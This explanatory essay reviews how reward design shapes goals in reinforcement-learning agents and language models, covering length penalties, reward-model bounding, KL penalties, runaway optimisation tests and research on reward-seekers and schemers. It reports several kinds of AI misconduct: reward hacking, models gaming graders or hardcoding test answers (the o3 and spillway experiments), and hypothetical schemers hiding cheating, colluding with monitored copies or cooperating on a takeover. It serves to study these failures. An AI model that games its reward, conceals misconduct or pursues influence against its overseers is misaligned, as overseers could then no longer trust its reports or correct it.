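A token limit raises the question of how to score an answer that reaches it. An algorithm with a value function could bootstrap at the cutoff, as it does after other truncations, but GRPO doesn't learn a value function.

By default, DAPO's experiments penalized answers that the length limit cut off. Sound reasoning could then lose reward just for being long, which made the training signal noisy. Leaving these answers out of the updates raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. A gradual penalty, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%. This penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens, falls steadily to −1 at 20,480 and is added to the score for correctness. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

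Below 16,384 tokens, extra checking doesn't reduce the reward. Above that, each token reduces it by 1/4,096 of a point. One more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.02 to the expected reward, so it justifies at most 81 extra tokens. The penalty therefore limits how much extra checking is worthwhile, just as a small cost per liter limited how much extra water was worth keeping in the tank.

Answer length can also change when the reward has no length term. The original GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens within each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the influence of one in a 1,000-token answer. Repetition and gibberish in long answers are then corrected too weakly, and *DAPO* reports that this let answer lengths grow in an unhealthy way. DAPO weights every token equally instead.

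### A requested length and a maximum length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, come close to a direct comparison of a setpoint with a cap. They took a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and added a request to each math problem, such as to think for 2,000 tokens. For their first model, L1-Exact, the reward was

reward = correct − 0.0003 × abs(requested length − actual length)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then trained this model further to respect a maximum length. The resulting model, L1-Max, had the reward

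reward = correct × clip(α × (maximum length − actual length) + 0.5)

where the clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. The table shows the reward for a correct answer when the requested or maximum length is 2,000 tokens and α is also 0.0003.

| Actual length | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0 |

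L1-Exact has a setpoint at 2,000 tokens. L1-Max does more than cap length, because its reward keeps rising as the answer gets shorter, until the answer is about 1,667 tokens under the maximum. DAPO's penalty is closer to a pure cap because it is constant below 16,384 tokens.

L1-Exact still gains reward by matching the requested length when it cannot solve the problem, while L1-Max gets 0 for a wrong answer of any length.

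On math problems, the average length of L1-Exact's answers was about 3% off the request. Answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short in this average, much as SatisfIA's agents can be on target only on average. The root-mean-square error, in which they do not cancel out, was 18%. Another 500 steps of training reduced it to 10%, but the average error barely changed. Length control was weaker on subjects outside the training data, with average errors of 21% for general reasoning and 41% for general knowledge. The largest errors came when users requested long answers to knowledge questions, which rarely need them.

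Training to hit an exact length lowered L1-Exact's accuracy by about 1% compared with a version of the same model trained without length requests, mostly because of the AIME problems. Aggarwal and Welleck report that L1-Max matched that unrestricted version overall and often used as few as half the tokens of L1-Exact. When both wrote short answers, averaging 720 to 760 tokens, L1-Max solved 46.2% of the problems in four math tests and L1-Exact solved 41.2%. However, on AIME 2025, L1-Exact scored 22.5% and L1-Max 21.5%, compared with 25.4% for the unrestricted version.

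L1-Exact uses the same number of tokens on easy and hard problems, whereas L1-Max can use fewer on easy ones. A target length is therefore a poor match for the amount of thinking a problem needs. Some of the extra length went into checking, since words associated with self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones.

As with the Pong agent, the user chooses the target. But in Pong, an outside program calculated the remaining gap and gave it to the network. L1 receives the request and the text it has written so far, without a running count, so the network itself must estimate when it has written enough. L1 is therefore better evidence that a trained network can regulate a quantity, although its behavior does not show how it does so.

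### Bounded scores from a reward model

Math answers are easy to check, but for open-ended requests developers often use a reward model. This is a network trained on human preferences to score answers, and its scores may have no fixed upper limit. A language model can also learn to give answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of reshaping these scores. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their own method scores the model's answer and a reference answer to the same request, and sets

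reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r and r_ref are the two scores and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer. Equal scores give a reward of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Increasing the lead from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004, but it still adds something, so the reward is bounded without being satiable.

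Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model with PPO under each method. They then measured how often DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the trained model's outputs better than the starting model's, adjusting for length.

| Reward during training | Win rate | Answer length compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
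| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

When training used the raw score, the reward model's scores kept rising while the answers got much worse. Clipping did not help, although it set upper and lower limits on the score at any moment. These limits can rise with the average score, which might explain the failure, but the fourth method also has moving limits and worked well. Bounding the reward is therefore not enough by itself to prevent reward hacking.

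Fu and colleagues conclude that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off, because the reward model is easiest to exploit at high scores. They also argue that very large rewards make it hard for PPO to learn its value function. In line with this, bounding the reward with a sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which has no value function. Fu and colleagues bounded the reward for much the same reason that Mnih and colleagues clipped Atari scores.

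### The pull toward a reference model

Developers also often limit how far training can move a model from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. At each token, the algorithm subtracts

η × log(probability under the trained model/probability under the reference model)

from the reward, where η sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the tokens that the trained model might write, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and positive if they differ in any way.

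This penalty can create a setpoint even when the reward has none. Suppose the reference model chooses between two answers and picks the right one half the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and η is 1. If the trained model also picks the right answer half the time, the penalty is zero and the objective is 0.5. The objective peaks at 0.62 when the model is right 73% of the time, then falls to 0.31 at 100% because the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy.

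The peak depends on the size of the reward relative to the penalty. If η were 0.1, the model would do best by picking the right answer 99.995% of the time. Multiplying the reward by 10 would have the same effect, so the scale of the reward matters, as it does for agents that choose partly at random.

The setpoint applies to the model's probabilities of choosing each word. After five right answers in a row, the model in the example would still pick the right answer to the next question 73% of the time. It doesn't count its successes or try to correct for having too many. The comparison with the reference model also happens in the training program, which doesn't run when people use the trained model.

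Strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference model, can restrain a model that is gaming its reward. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward model's scores fell and the win rate improved. Some current methods omit the penalty. DAPO's designers removed it, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models on very long answers, also omits it, while *Multi²* (2026) keeps a KL penalty for its agents.

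### Language models with levels to maintain

A user can give a language model a task with a setpoint, whatever reward the model was trained on. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on such tasks in ten runs of 100 steps each. At every step, the model received a short report on its situation and replied with an amount to consume.

In one task, the model had to keep a single bodily level near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. It could raise the level by eating but could lower it only by waiting. The reward fell if the level was too far above or below the target. Both models mostly succeeded, including when they had to wait.

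When both models had to maintain two independent levels, each with a target of 100, they often pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o-mini had both levels within 5 of their targets at step 41, but then began consuming too much for the second, which ended 227 above its target. In another run, the second level finished 10,978 above its target while the first was only 3 above, so the model had not lost the ability to regulate a level.

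Another task had no setpoint. The model could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two goods, and each additional unit of a good earned less than the one before, so the best policy was to keep the two totals balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out balanced but put all 10 units into the first good from step 11 on, finishing with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Performance improved with a hint that balance earns more, but some runs still failed.

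Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to classify the failures rather than rank the models, so they do not report failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that some runs succeeded to the end, but models that started to fail usually did not recover. The examples do not show how common such failures are.

One explanation they offer is that the models fall back on unlimited maximization, which they describe as the default assumption in reinforcement learning. They also suspect that developers train models on simple sums of several rewards. If each unit of either good always earned a reward of 1, putting all 10 units into one good would earn as much as dividing them equally, so training on such sums would not favor balance.

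The prompts are another possible cause, because they ended by telling the model to "optimise for the best rewards", which could encourage it to consume more. The success of the hint confirms that wording matters. But the prompt for a single level ended the same way, and the models handled that task well. Too much consumption also lowered the reward, so a model that followed the instruction correctly would have stopped.

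A third explanation is that the models copied their own earlier replies, which stayed in the conversation. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o-mini's consumption for the second level rose from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and 35 and, with some interruptions, eventually to 325. Such regular steps look more like the continuation of a number sequence than an attempt to earn reward. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favors this explanation but does not explain why the problem appears only with several objectives. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studies a related tendency of long conversations between models to settle into stable patterns whatever the topic.

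The models did not need the earlier replies to do the task, so hiding those replies would help to separate these explanations. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a follow-up plan from the same research group, Three Laws, proposes varying the prompts and measuring the results with a "Runaway Index". In December 2025, the group also published a research agenda for training models with rewards that level off or have a setpoint. The group's list of posts up to July 2026 contains no newer test of homeostasis.

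The two models in the experiments are also old, and neither is a reasoning model of the kind developers train heavily on pass-or-fail rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave testing such models as an open question. The results therefore provide little evidence about how training like DAPO's affects a model's ability to keep to a target.

Agents can still lose track of the objective on long tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift and addresses it by training a separate agent to monitor the models doing the work and steer them back when they stray, without changing those models.

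## Which training choices could give an agent an internal target

An agent has an internal target if its network represents some value, compares the current state with that value and acts to reduce the difference. A designer can write a setpoint into the reward, or a user can ask for one in a prompt, but the network may perform well without making this comparison. Training strengthens behavior that earned reward in the situations it covered, and very different goals can lead to the same behavior in those situations.

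### When wanting 60 liters looks like wanting more

Suppose the water tank starts each episode with 10 liters, the agent can add or release at most 1 liter per step, and the episode ends after 40 steps. The designer uses the peak reward, which is highest at 60 liters. The best policy is to add a liter at every step, which brings the level to 50. An agent with a target of exactly 60 liters will do this, and so will one that maximizes the amount of water. Both pass through the same states and earn the same rewards, so training on this reward does not favor either goal.

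An agent can also end up with a target that its designer never intended. Suppose the designer uses the rising reward, x/100, and every training tank holds 100 liters. An agent that has learned to keep 100 liters in the tank will behave the same in training as one that has learned to fill the tank, but in a 200-liter tank it would stop at 100 liters.

The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a companion post to their paper on o3, mentions a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of the disease.

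When the reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, that depends on other factors, such as the network's structure and its earlier training. A small network with no earlier training may be more likely to learn "add water", since nothing in its experience requires a rule about stopping. A language model has been trained on text about thermostats and appetites, so it already has some concept of having enough.

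### What training would have to include

Changing the tank example shows which conditions would separate the two goals.

For training to favor an agent that targets 60 liters, the level must be able to pass 60 liters, and the reward must fall when it does. If episodes last 100 steps, both agents reach 60 liters at step 50. Over the remaining 50 steps, the agent that targets 60 liters earns 50, while the one that maximizes the level fills the tank and earns only 29.7, so training will favor the first. Under the plateau reward both would earn 50, so longer episodes alone would not make training favor the agent with the target.

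An agent can learn to avoid excess even if the reward formula doesn't penalize it. Yoshida and Man use the term "vulnerability" for cases in which an agent's condition affects its ability to look after itself. If the tank's pump failed whenever the level rose above 80 liters, an agent rewarded only for keeping the pump running would learn to avoid high levels. It could acquire an upper limit on water as a means to that end.

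The run must also continue after the agent reaches the target. If every episode ended at 60 liters, "keep adding water" would work perfectly.

Training must include disturbances that raise the water level and others that lower it. If every episode starts at 10 liters and nothing else affects the level, the agent can add water for 50 steps and then do nothing, without looking at the gauge. Random leaks would make that routine fail, but the agent could still succeed by adding water whenever the level was below 60. It wouldn't need to learn to release water unless something, such as rain, sometimes pushed the level too high.

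Even then, the agent may have no represented target. It could learn a separate reflex for each gauge reading, such as adding water at 59, doing nothing at 60 and releasing water at 61. Its behavior would look the same as if it compared each reading with 60. To make the comparison useful, the designer can add a dial that sets the target anywhere from 20 to 80 liters. In whole liters, there are 61 dial settings and 101 gauge readings, so an agent relying on reflexes would need 6,161 of them. An agent that subtracts the gauge reading from the dial setting can handle every combination with one rule. A large network might still memorize many of the combinations, but the designer could check for this by testing dial settings not used in training.

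The agent must be able to see the dial that shows the target. Suppose the target is 40 liters in half of the episodes and 80 in the rest, and the agent can't tell which. Any level from 40 to 80 liters is 20 liters off on average, so if the penalty is the distance from the target, the agent has no reason to prefer any of these levels over the others. If the penalty is the squared distance, the agent would settle at 60 liters, which is never the target.

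The drawback of a dial is that the target lies outside the agent, as it did for the Pong agent that received requests for a final score. The agent learns to compare but has no preferred level of its own. A designer who wanted it to hold a target could switch off the dial in some episodes and always reward 60 liters in those. The network would then have to supply the number itself, and it could reuse the comparison it learned with the dial on. This method is plausible but untested.

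### How the common devices compare

The table applies these conditions to common training choices. "Direct" means experiments measured whether agents regulated the quantity, and "argument" means the answer follows from the reward formula alone.

| Training choice | Does excess cost anything? | Does the run continue past the target? | Must the agent correct in both directions? | Does the agent see a target that varies? | Evidence |
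|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | No | There is no target | No | No | Argument |
| Time limit | No | There is no target | No | No | Argument |
| Clipping each reward | No | There is no target | No | No | Argument |
| Distance from a fixed setpoint | Yes, if the agent can overshoot | If the designer allows it | If disturbances come from both sides | Usually not | Direct for regulation, argument for an internal target |
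| Requested return, with a penalty on both sides | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent can gain and lose points | Yes | Direct: the Pong agent met most requests |
| Requested length | Yes | Yes, the model can keep writing | No | Yes | Direct: L1's answers averaged about 3% off |

Discounting, time limits and clipping do not meet the first condition because none of them makes an extra unit of reward worse than no extra reward. They could contribute to a target only by accident, for example if every tank in training happened to hold 100 liters.

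A distance reward can also fail to train an agent to correct deviations in both directions. Metoyer's agents could not overshoot their setpoints, so they could never learn from the reward to correct an excess.

L1 cannot delete words it has already written, so it has to stop in time, and its training gives it no practice in returning to a target after overshooting it. BioBlue tested something different, because its targets appeared only in the prompt.

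All of the direct evidence in the table is behavioral. It shows that trained networks can regulate a quantity, but not whether they do so by comparing that quantity with a value represented inside the network.

### Do agents inherit the time limits of their training?

An agent without a target might still have limited aims if it cared only about a limited period. For example, it might want as many coins as possible before the current episode ends. Having a time limit is separate from having a target, since an agent could instead want to own exactly ten coins, no matter when it gets them.

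The hopping robot kept going far beyond the length of its training episodes, but it had no plans that extended from one episode into the next. The concern is that more capable AIs might have such plans.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. One conversation can contain two episodes, for example if a model does some work and then receives a separate reward for finding mistakes in it. An episode can also span many conversations that contribute to one project and share one reward. The longer the AI thinks its episode is, the more it could do within it, including taking power from people to secure its reward.

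### The behavioral selection model

*Fitness-Seekers* builds on the behavioral selection model, a way of predicting which motives training will leave in an AI. The model treats a motive as something that influences the AI's actions and gains or loses influence because of their results. It arranges those results in a chain:

1. The AI acts, for example by writing code.
2. The actions earn a reward.
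3. Training strengthens the motives behind well-rewarded actions.
4. Those motives influence what the AI does in deployment, when people put it to use.
5. The AI's behavior in deployment has long-term effects on the world.

To judge a candidate motive, we ask how strongly an AI that pursued it would cause training to preserve it. Redwood Research describes three kinds of motive that can do about equally well:

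- A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment, or something that closely leads to it, such as reward.
- A schemer wants a long-term effect, and seeks influence in deployment as a way to get it.
- A mixture of narrower motives can also lead to high reward, for example if an AI wants to pass tests and to please whoever is grading it.

All three can behave identically throughout training, so which one training produces depends on what kinds of computation a network learns most easily. Redwood Research argues that fitness-seekers and schemers have an advantage because each has a single goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer also has to reason that reward will serve its long-term goal. If it never needs this step in training, the step may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

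Suppose that passing every test earns a score of 1, the maximum. An AI that wants the highest possible score and one that regards 1 as enough will both try to earn 1. Both motives fit the training reward equally well, so we cannot infer from the reward which one the AI has.

Redwood Research distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seekers. One wants reward for the current episode, and another wants only a high return on its current action. These two behave the same when there is a single reward at the end and no discounting, but discounting can make them behave differently. For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 1 now and 1.05 two steps later, with gamma at 0.95. The later reward adds only 0.95² × 1.05 ≈ 0.95 to the return on the current action, so the second agent takes the 1. An agent that wants the largest undiscounted total for the episode waits for the 1.05. A third kind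 of fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment and will give up reward to keep it.

An agent that cares only about its current action might be safer, since it could hardly take over the world in one step. But this only partly reassures Redwood Research, because many instances of the agent, each choosing one action, might still cooperate on a takeover that benefited them all.

### Why reward-seeking might stay within the episode

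The most direct argument is that training rewards nothing beyond the episode and can also punish concern for later events. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a model with five minutes to solve a math problem. If the model cares about the problem being solved eventually, it might spend the time writing a letter urging others to work on it over the next century. It would then earn no reward, and training would weaken the motive behind the letter.

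Training that connects episodes could add to this pressure. Suppose a model cheats on a task and then earns a separate reward for confessing. If its target is reward in the current episode only, it confesses, because the reward for the original task no longer matters. If its target is total reward over many episodes, it might give up the reward for confessing and hide the trick so that it can use it again.

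Redwood Research makes a similar point about an AI that monitors another copy of itself. If the monitor's only goal is its own reward, it gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misconduct. This could change if the misconduct became too subtle for people to recognize, because the monitor would no longer expect a reward for reporting it.

### How longer-term goals could arise and survive

Carlsmith argues that goals have no time limits by default. The instruction "Solve this problem" doesn't specify when the solution stops mattering, and a model given only five minutes to work on it might still care about the answer an hour later. Making a model indifferent to everything after the episode could take extra work.

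A model may not represent the boundaries that matter to its designers. It might measure time in words written or moves made, which don't match fixed amounts of clock time because the training program pauses, restarts and runs at different speeds. A model that has learned to finish within 100 clicks has not necessarily learned to ignore outcomes after a certain number of minutes.

A longer-term goal can arise by accident. Suppose a model learns to collect gold coins before it knows that it is in training. "Get coins in this episode" and "get coins over all time" lead to the same actions if the model never has to choose between them. Later, the model may realize that it is in training and that training could change its goal. If its goal is to get coins over all time, it then has a reason to earn high rewards so that training doesn't change that goal, and training no longer works against the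 goal.

Alternatively, the model might have no clear goal for much of its training, only habits and impulses. If it later reflects on them and tries to make them consistent, it might decide that it wants coins over all time. Carlsmith notes that some people have reached very long-term goals through reflection, but doubts that we should rely much on this comparison. Many people do not reflect in this way, and some who do still choose short-term goals.

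Training might also create a long-term goal because the goal makes the model work harder for reward. This route looks more difficult because training changes a network through many small adjustments, and each one generally has to improve the reward. Extending a goal by a few minutes may not help if only a goal that extends for years brings a benefit. Carlsmith compares it with trying to turn someone who mainly wants to spend time with family into a person devoted to the distant future by slightly changing the strengths of a few connections in the brain. But Carlsmith does not rule this route out, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve in a very large network are unreliable.

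The argument for longer-term goals therefore depends heavily on when those goals appear. A long-term goal that arises before the model understands training is easier to detect and remove than one that arises afterward.

### Tests that could tell these goals apart

Suppose a model can take 3 coins in this episode or give them up for 10 coins in the next. A model that cares only about the current episode takes the 3. One that wants coins over all time takes the 10, and training can then penalize that choice. Carlsmith sees such tests as a reason for optimism, as long as the model does not know that it is in training. If it knows, a model with a long-term goal might take the 3 coins to protect that goal, and the test would no longer distinguish the two kinds of model.

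Redwood Research also discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully tell an AI that it controls its own training process inside an isolated container, then watch whether it gives itself the maximum reward. An AI that cares only about the current episode has every reason to do so, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it. An AI that wants influence in deployment would refuse, but a well-behaved AI would too, so developers can't tell the two apart by their refusal.

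An AI may also doubt that the offer is honest. If developers train it not to accept the offer, it may only learn to disbelieve them. Redwood Research warns that repeatedly training away visible reward-seeking could select for motives harder to notice.

So far, the evidence on real models shows more about whether they seek reward than how far ahead they look. In one test, Højmark and colleagues asked a late snapshot of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Tests of coding style suggested that training had specifically increased the grader's influence, since the model's responses to users and to OpenAI's leadership changed little.

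They also applied the measure to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to game its rewards. On one question of coding style, the effect of the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in this version. The measure therefore seems to detect a real difference between models. But it doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval, or test whether the model would stop once it had a perfect score.

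Other evidence suggests that the effect has limits. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models trained on tasks where they could cheat. Their behavior was consistent with having learned either to seek apparent success or habits that carry over only to similar tasks. A contributor to the discussion in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects that an AI that always sought reward for the episode would be less trustworthy in everyday use than current models are. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that current models seek only reward, but a model with several motives could still seek reward when it thinks someone is grading it.

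### Giving an AI a score that can be enough

If a bounded reward does not determine whether an AI has a satiable goal, developers could try to influence this in another way. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes doing so by giving the AI a harmless wish to score well on the current task. The pressure to cheat that comes from flawed rewards would be channeled into this wish, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam.

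Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model that it wants to score well and that a perfect score satisfies this wish. If the model then cheated for reward, the developers would hope that training strengthened this wish instead of a more dangerous motive. In deployment, they would promise the model a perfect score for anything it did that wasn't dangerous. It would gain nothing by cheating, so its other motives could guide it.

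This works only if the model's desire has an upper limit. Suppose a model values an outcome at 10 × score + helpfulness, where both range from 0 to 1. Suppose also that it cannot solve a programming task but can write code that fools the tests.

| | Fool the tests | Admit failure |
|---|---|---|
| Score depends on the tests | 10 × 1 + 0 = 10 | 10 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Full marks guaranteed | 10 × 1 + 0 = 10 | 10 × 1 + 1 = 11 |

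The promise makes the score equal for both actions, so the model chooses the more helpful one, even though helpfulness has only a tenth of the score's weight. If the model believed that scores could go higher and wanted more than 1, a promised score of 1 would leave it with a reason to cheat. The preference has a plateau rather than a setpoint, because the model would not object to a score above 1.

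The model also has to believe the promise. In the example, if it assigns probability q to the promise being false, admitting failure is worth 10 × (1 − q) + 1, which is more than 10 only if q is below 0.1. If the model valued its score more, q would have to be even lower. Redwood Research therefore wants the spillway to include a tendency to believe developers about scores.

The earlier proposal to satiate preferences that an AI already has faces a similar problem. Redwood Research suggests finding a reward that the AI likes about as much as a 99% chance of the outcome it wants most among those that take few resources. If the AI fully trusts its developers and has no more ambitious goals, it should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 99% sure of success. If it thinks they are only 90% likely to keep their promise, the threshold falls to about 89%.

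Finding out what an AI wants may be difficult. When Redwood Research tried a simple version of this procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences. It was unclear how far to believe these denials, because the model might have expected disapproval for admitting to the preferences.

### Redwood Research's own doubts

A promised score can only stop cheating that the model does to raise its score. Some cheating may be a reflex. A model that has learned to end a program early whenever tests fail might keep doing so without considering what it gains. Redwood Research hopes that a prominent wish to score well would make such reflexes less likely to develop. But the wish could also make the model cheat earlier and more often in training, which would give reflexes more chances to form.

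A satisfied model might also put in less effort. Perhaps it tries again after its code has failed ten times because it is seeking a high score. To keep some of that incentive, developers could guarantee 99% of the score and make the last 1% depend on the quality of the work. In the numerical example, admitting failure would then be worth at least 10 × 0.99 + 1 = 10.9, still more than the 10 for cheating. A large enough quality bonus would bring back the incentive to cheat.

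Further training could restore the lost effort, but Redwood Research warns that the model might adapt to the guaranteed reward, much as people get used to comfort. It might treat that reward as normal and seek more, or the prospect of losing it might affect its behavior less. Training hard for effort could therefore remove the satiable preference that the proposal depends on.

The most serious doubt is whether any good motives would remain. A model that wants only to score well can earn the maximum reward, so training might replace the wish to be helpful with the wish to score well. In the numerical example, helpfulness would then count for 0 instead of 1, and promising the model full marks would leave it indifferent between cheating and admitting failure. Redwood Research suggests mixing in other training that reinforces good motives, but says it does not know whether this would work.

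### The first experiment with a spillway

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes a first experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers trained it on programming problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so a correct program could not earn the reward. But the model could see all the tests and pass them by writing the expected answers into its code.

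Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on invented documents about an AI called PRISM-4, which has a mild wish for a score of 1 and considers 1.5 no better. They then showed it examples from 200 other problems in which PRISM-4 had no guaranteed score and decided to cheat. During reinforcement learning, they told the model in the prompt that the wish was unsatisfied. In the final test, they gave it new problems and told it that the score would be 1 in any case.

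For comparison, they used inoculation prompting, which means asking a model to cheat during training in the hope that it won't cheat when it isn't asked to. The table shows how often each model cheated in the final test.

| Method | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Documents and examples about PRISM-4 | About 10% |
| Documents about PRISM-4 only | About 100% |
| Best general prompt asking the model to cheat | About 50% |
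| Prompt describing the exact way to cheat | About 0% |

The first two models learned from the same kind of reward but behaved very differently afterward, which fits the view that reward alone does not determine which preferences an agent learns. But the low rate in the first row does not show that the model had a satiable preference. The examples contained the same kind of cheating as the later training, and the model was already cheating about 40% of the time when reinforcement learning began. It therefore had less left to learn, which may be why the training had less effect on its behavior in the final test. Six of the 95 runs did not fit this explanation.

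Readers who commented on *Early-stage empirical work on spillway motivations* suggested that the model might have learned to cheat under one prompt and not under another. To check, the experimenters could change a few words of the training prompt without promising a score. If cheating fell just as much, satisfaction would not explain the drop. Another suggested test would use the examples without the documents.

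The model also cheated on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned a score of 1. PRISM-4, as the documents describe it, would have had no reason to cheat on these. The experimenters acknowledge that the model had not properly absorbed the intended motives. Their comparison with inoculation prompting was also unequal, because only the spillway models had prior training.

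No later experiment on spillways seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is still unknown whether the method works with kinds of cheating that developers do not anticipate, or whether satisfied models become less useful.

### Looking for a target inside the network

Behavior alone may never show whether an agent has an internal target, so researchers would also have to examine its network. A target that works like a thermostat's has three parts: a represented goal, a represented current state, and a difference between them that drives the next action. The network might represent a goal and a current state without using them, so researchers would also need to change the represented goal and see whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

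Neural networks can act on such a difference when someone provides it. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) studies the PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error. A network with three weights can reproduce it exactly and can learn the best weights for the next step by itself. The network worked on simulated problems, including connected tanks and a heated chamber. But the designers supplied the error as an input, so this does not show that a network would discover the comparison on its own.

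Trained agents form other internal structures that nobody gives them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that had learned from reward without a built-in model of its environment. It used simple probes, which are small programs trained to extract particular information from a network's activity. In some levels of a game, the probes could read a complete plan for solving the level from the agent's internal memory. A plan describes a route to a result, but it does not need to include a target value that the agent would return to after overshooting.

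Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B while it moved through simple mazes. They could use this activity to recover a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, and to estimate how long the rest of the agent's route would be. Even on the largest grids (15 by 15 squares), the recovered positions were less than two steps off on average.

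These maps helped explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map recovered from the network. The agent's behavior could also mislead an observer about its goal. When a maze contained a useless key and no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

The study did not establish that the agent used the recovered positions to choose its moves. Replacing the activity in a single layer had no effect. Moves changed only when Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. A maze also has no equivalent of too much water, because the task ends when the agent reaches the goal.

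*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a working comparison. The researchers gave a language model lists of two to four programming tasks to complete in order. A set of 122 attention heads, the parts of the network that gather information from earlier text, carried a description of the next task. The researchers could recover this description more than 90% of the time three tokens before the model began writing the code. When they transplanted it into a run that used a different programming language, the model carried out the same task in that language.

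Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task list, works out from the code so far what it has already done, and turns to what is left. It does not seem to keep a goal in memory while it works. To test whether the model rereads the list, they made a larger set of 250 heads read a different list, and the model switched to the task on that list about 94% of the time.

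To test the second part, Sen Sharma and colleagues changed the model's record of its progress. For example, if the list contained tasks A, B and D and the model had finished only A, they took a run in which both A and B were finished and copied over the part of the heads' activity that guides their search. The model then skipped B and started D in about 57% of cases, compared with 3% when they used randomly chosen heads. This is good evidence that the model compares a goal with its progress, although the researchers say they have not mapped the whole mechanism.

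This comparison resembles an internal target in some ways, but the goal comes from outside, through the prompt, like the setting on the tank's dial. A list of tasks also has no setpoint, because finishing a task only shortens the list and the model never has to undo excess work.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have found a setpoint or an error signal that an agent formed through reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence that such agents have none, since researchers have mostly looked for maps, plans and task descriptions. A direct test could use the tank with a dial that is sometimes switched off. With the dial off and the tank at 60 liters, the experimenters would replace the network's representation of 60 with the one it uses for 80. An agent with an internal target should fill the tank to 80 liters, then release 10 if rain raises the level to 90.
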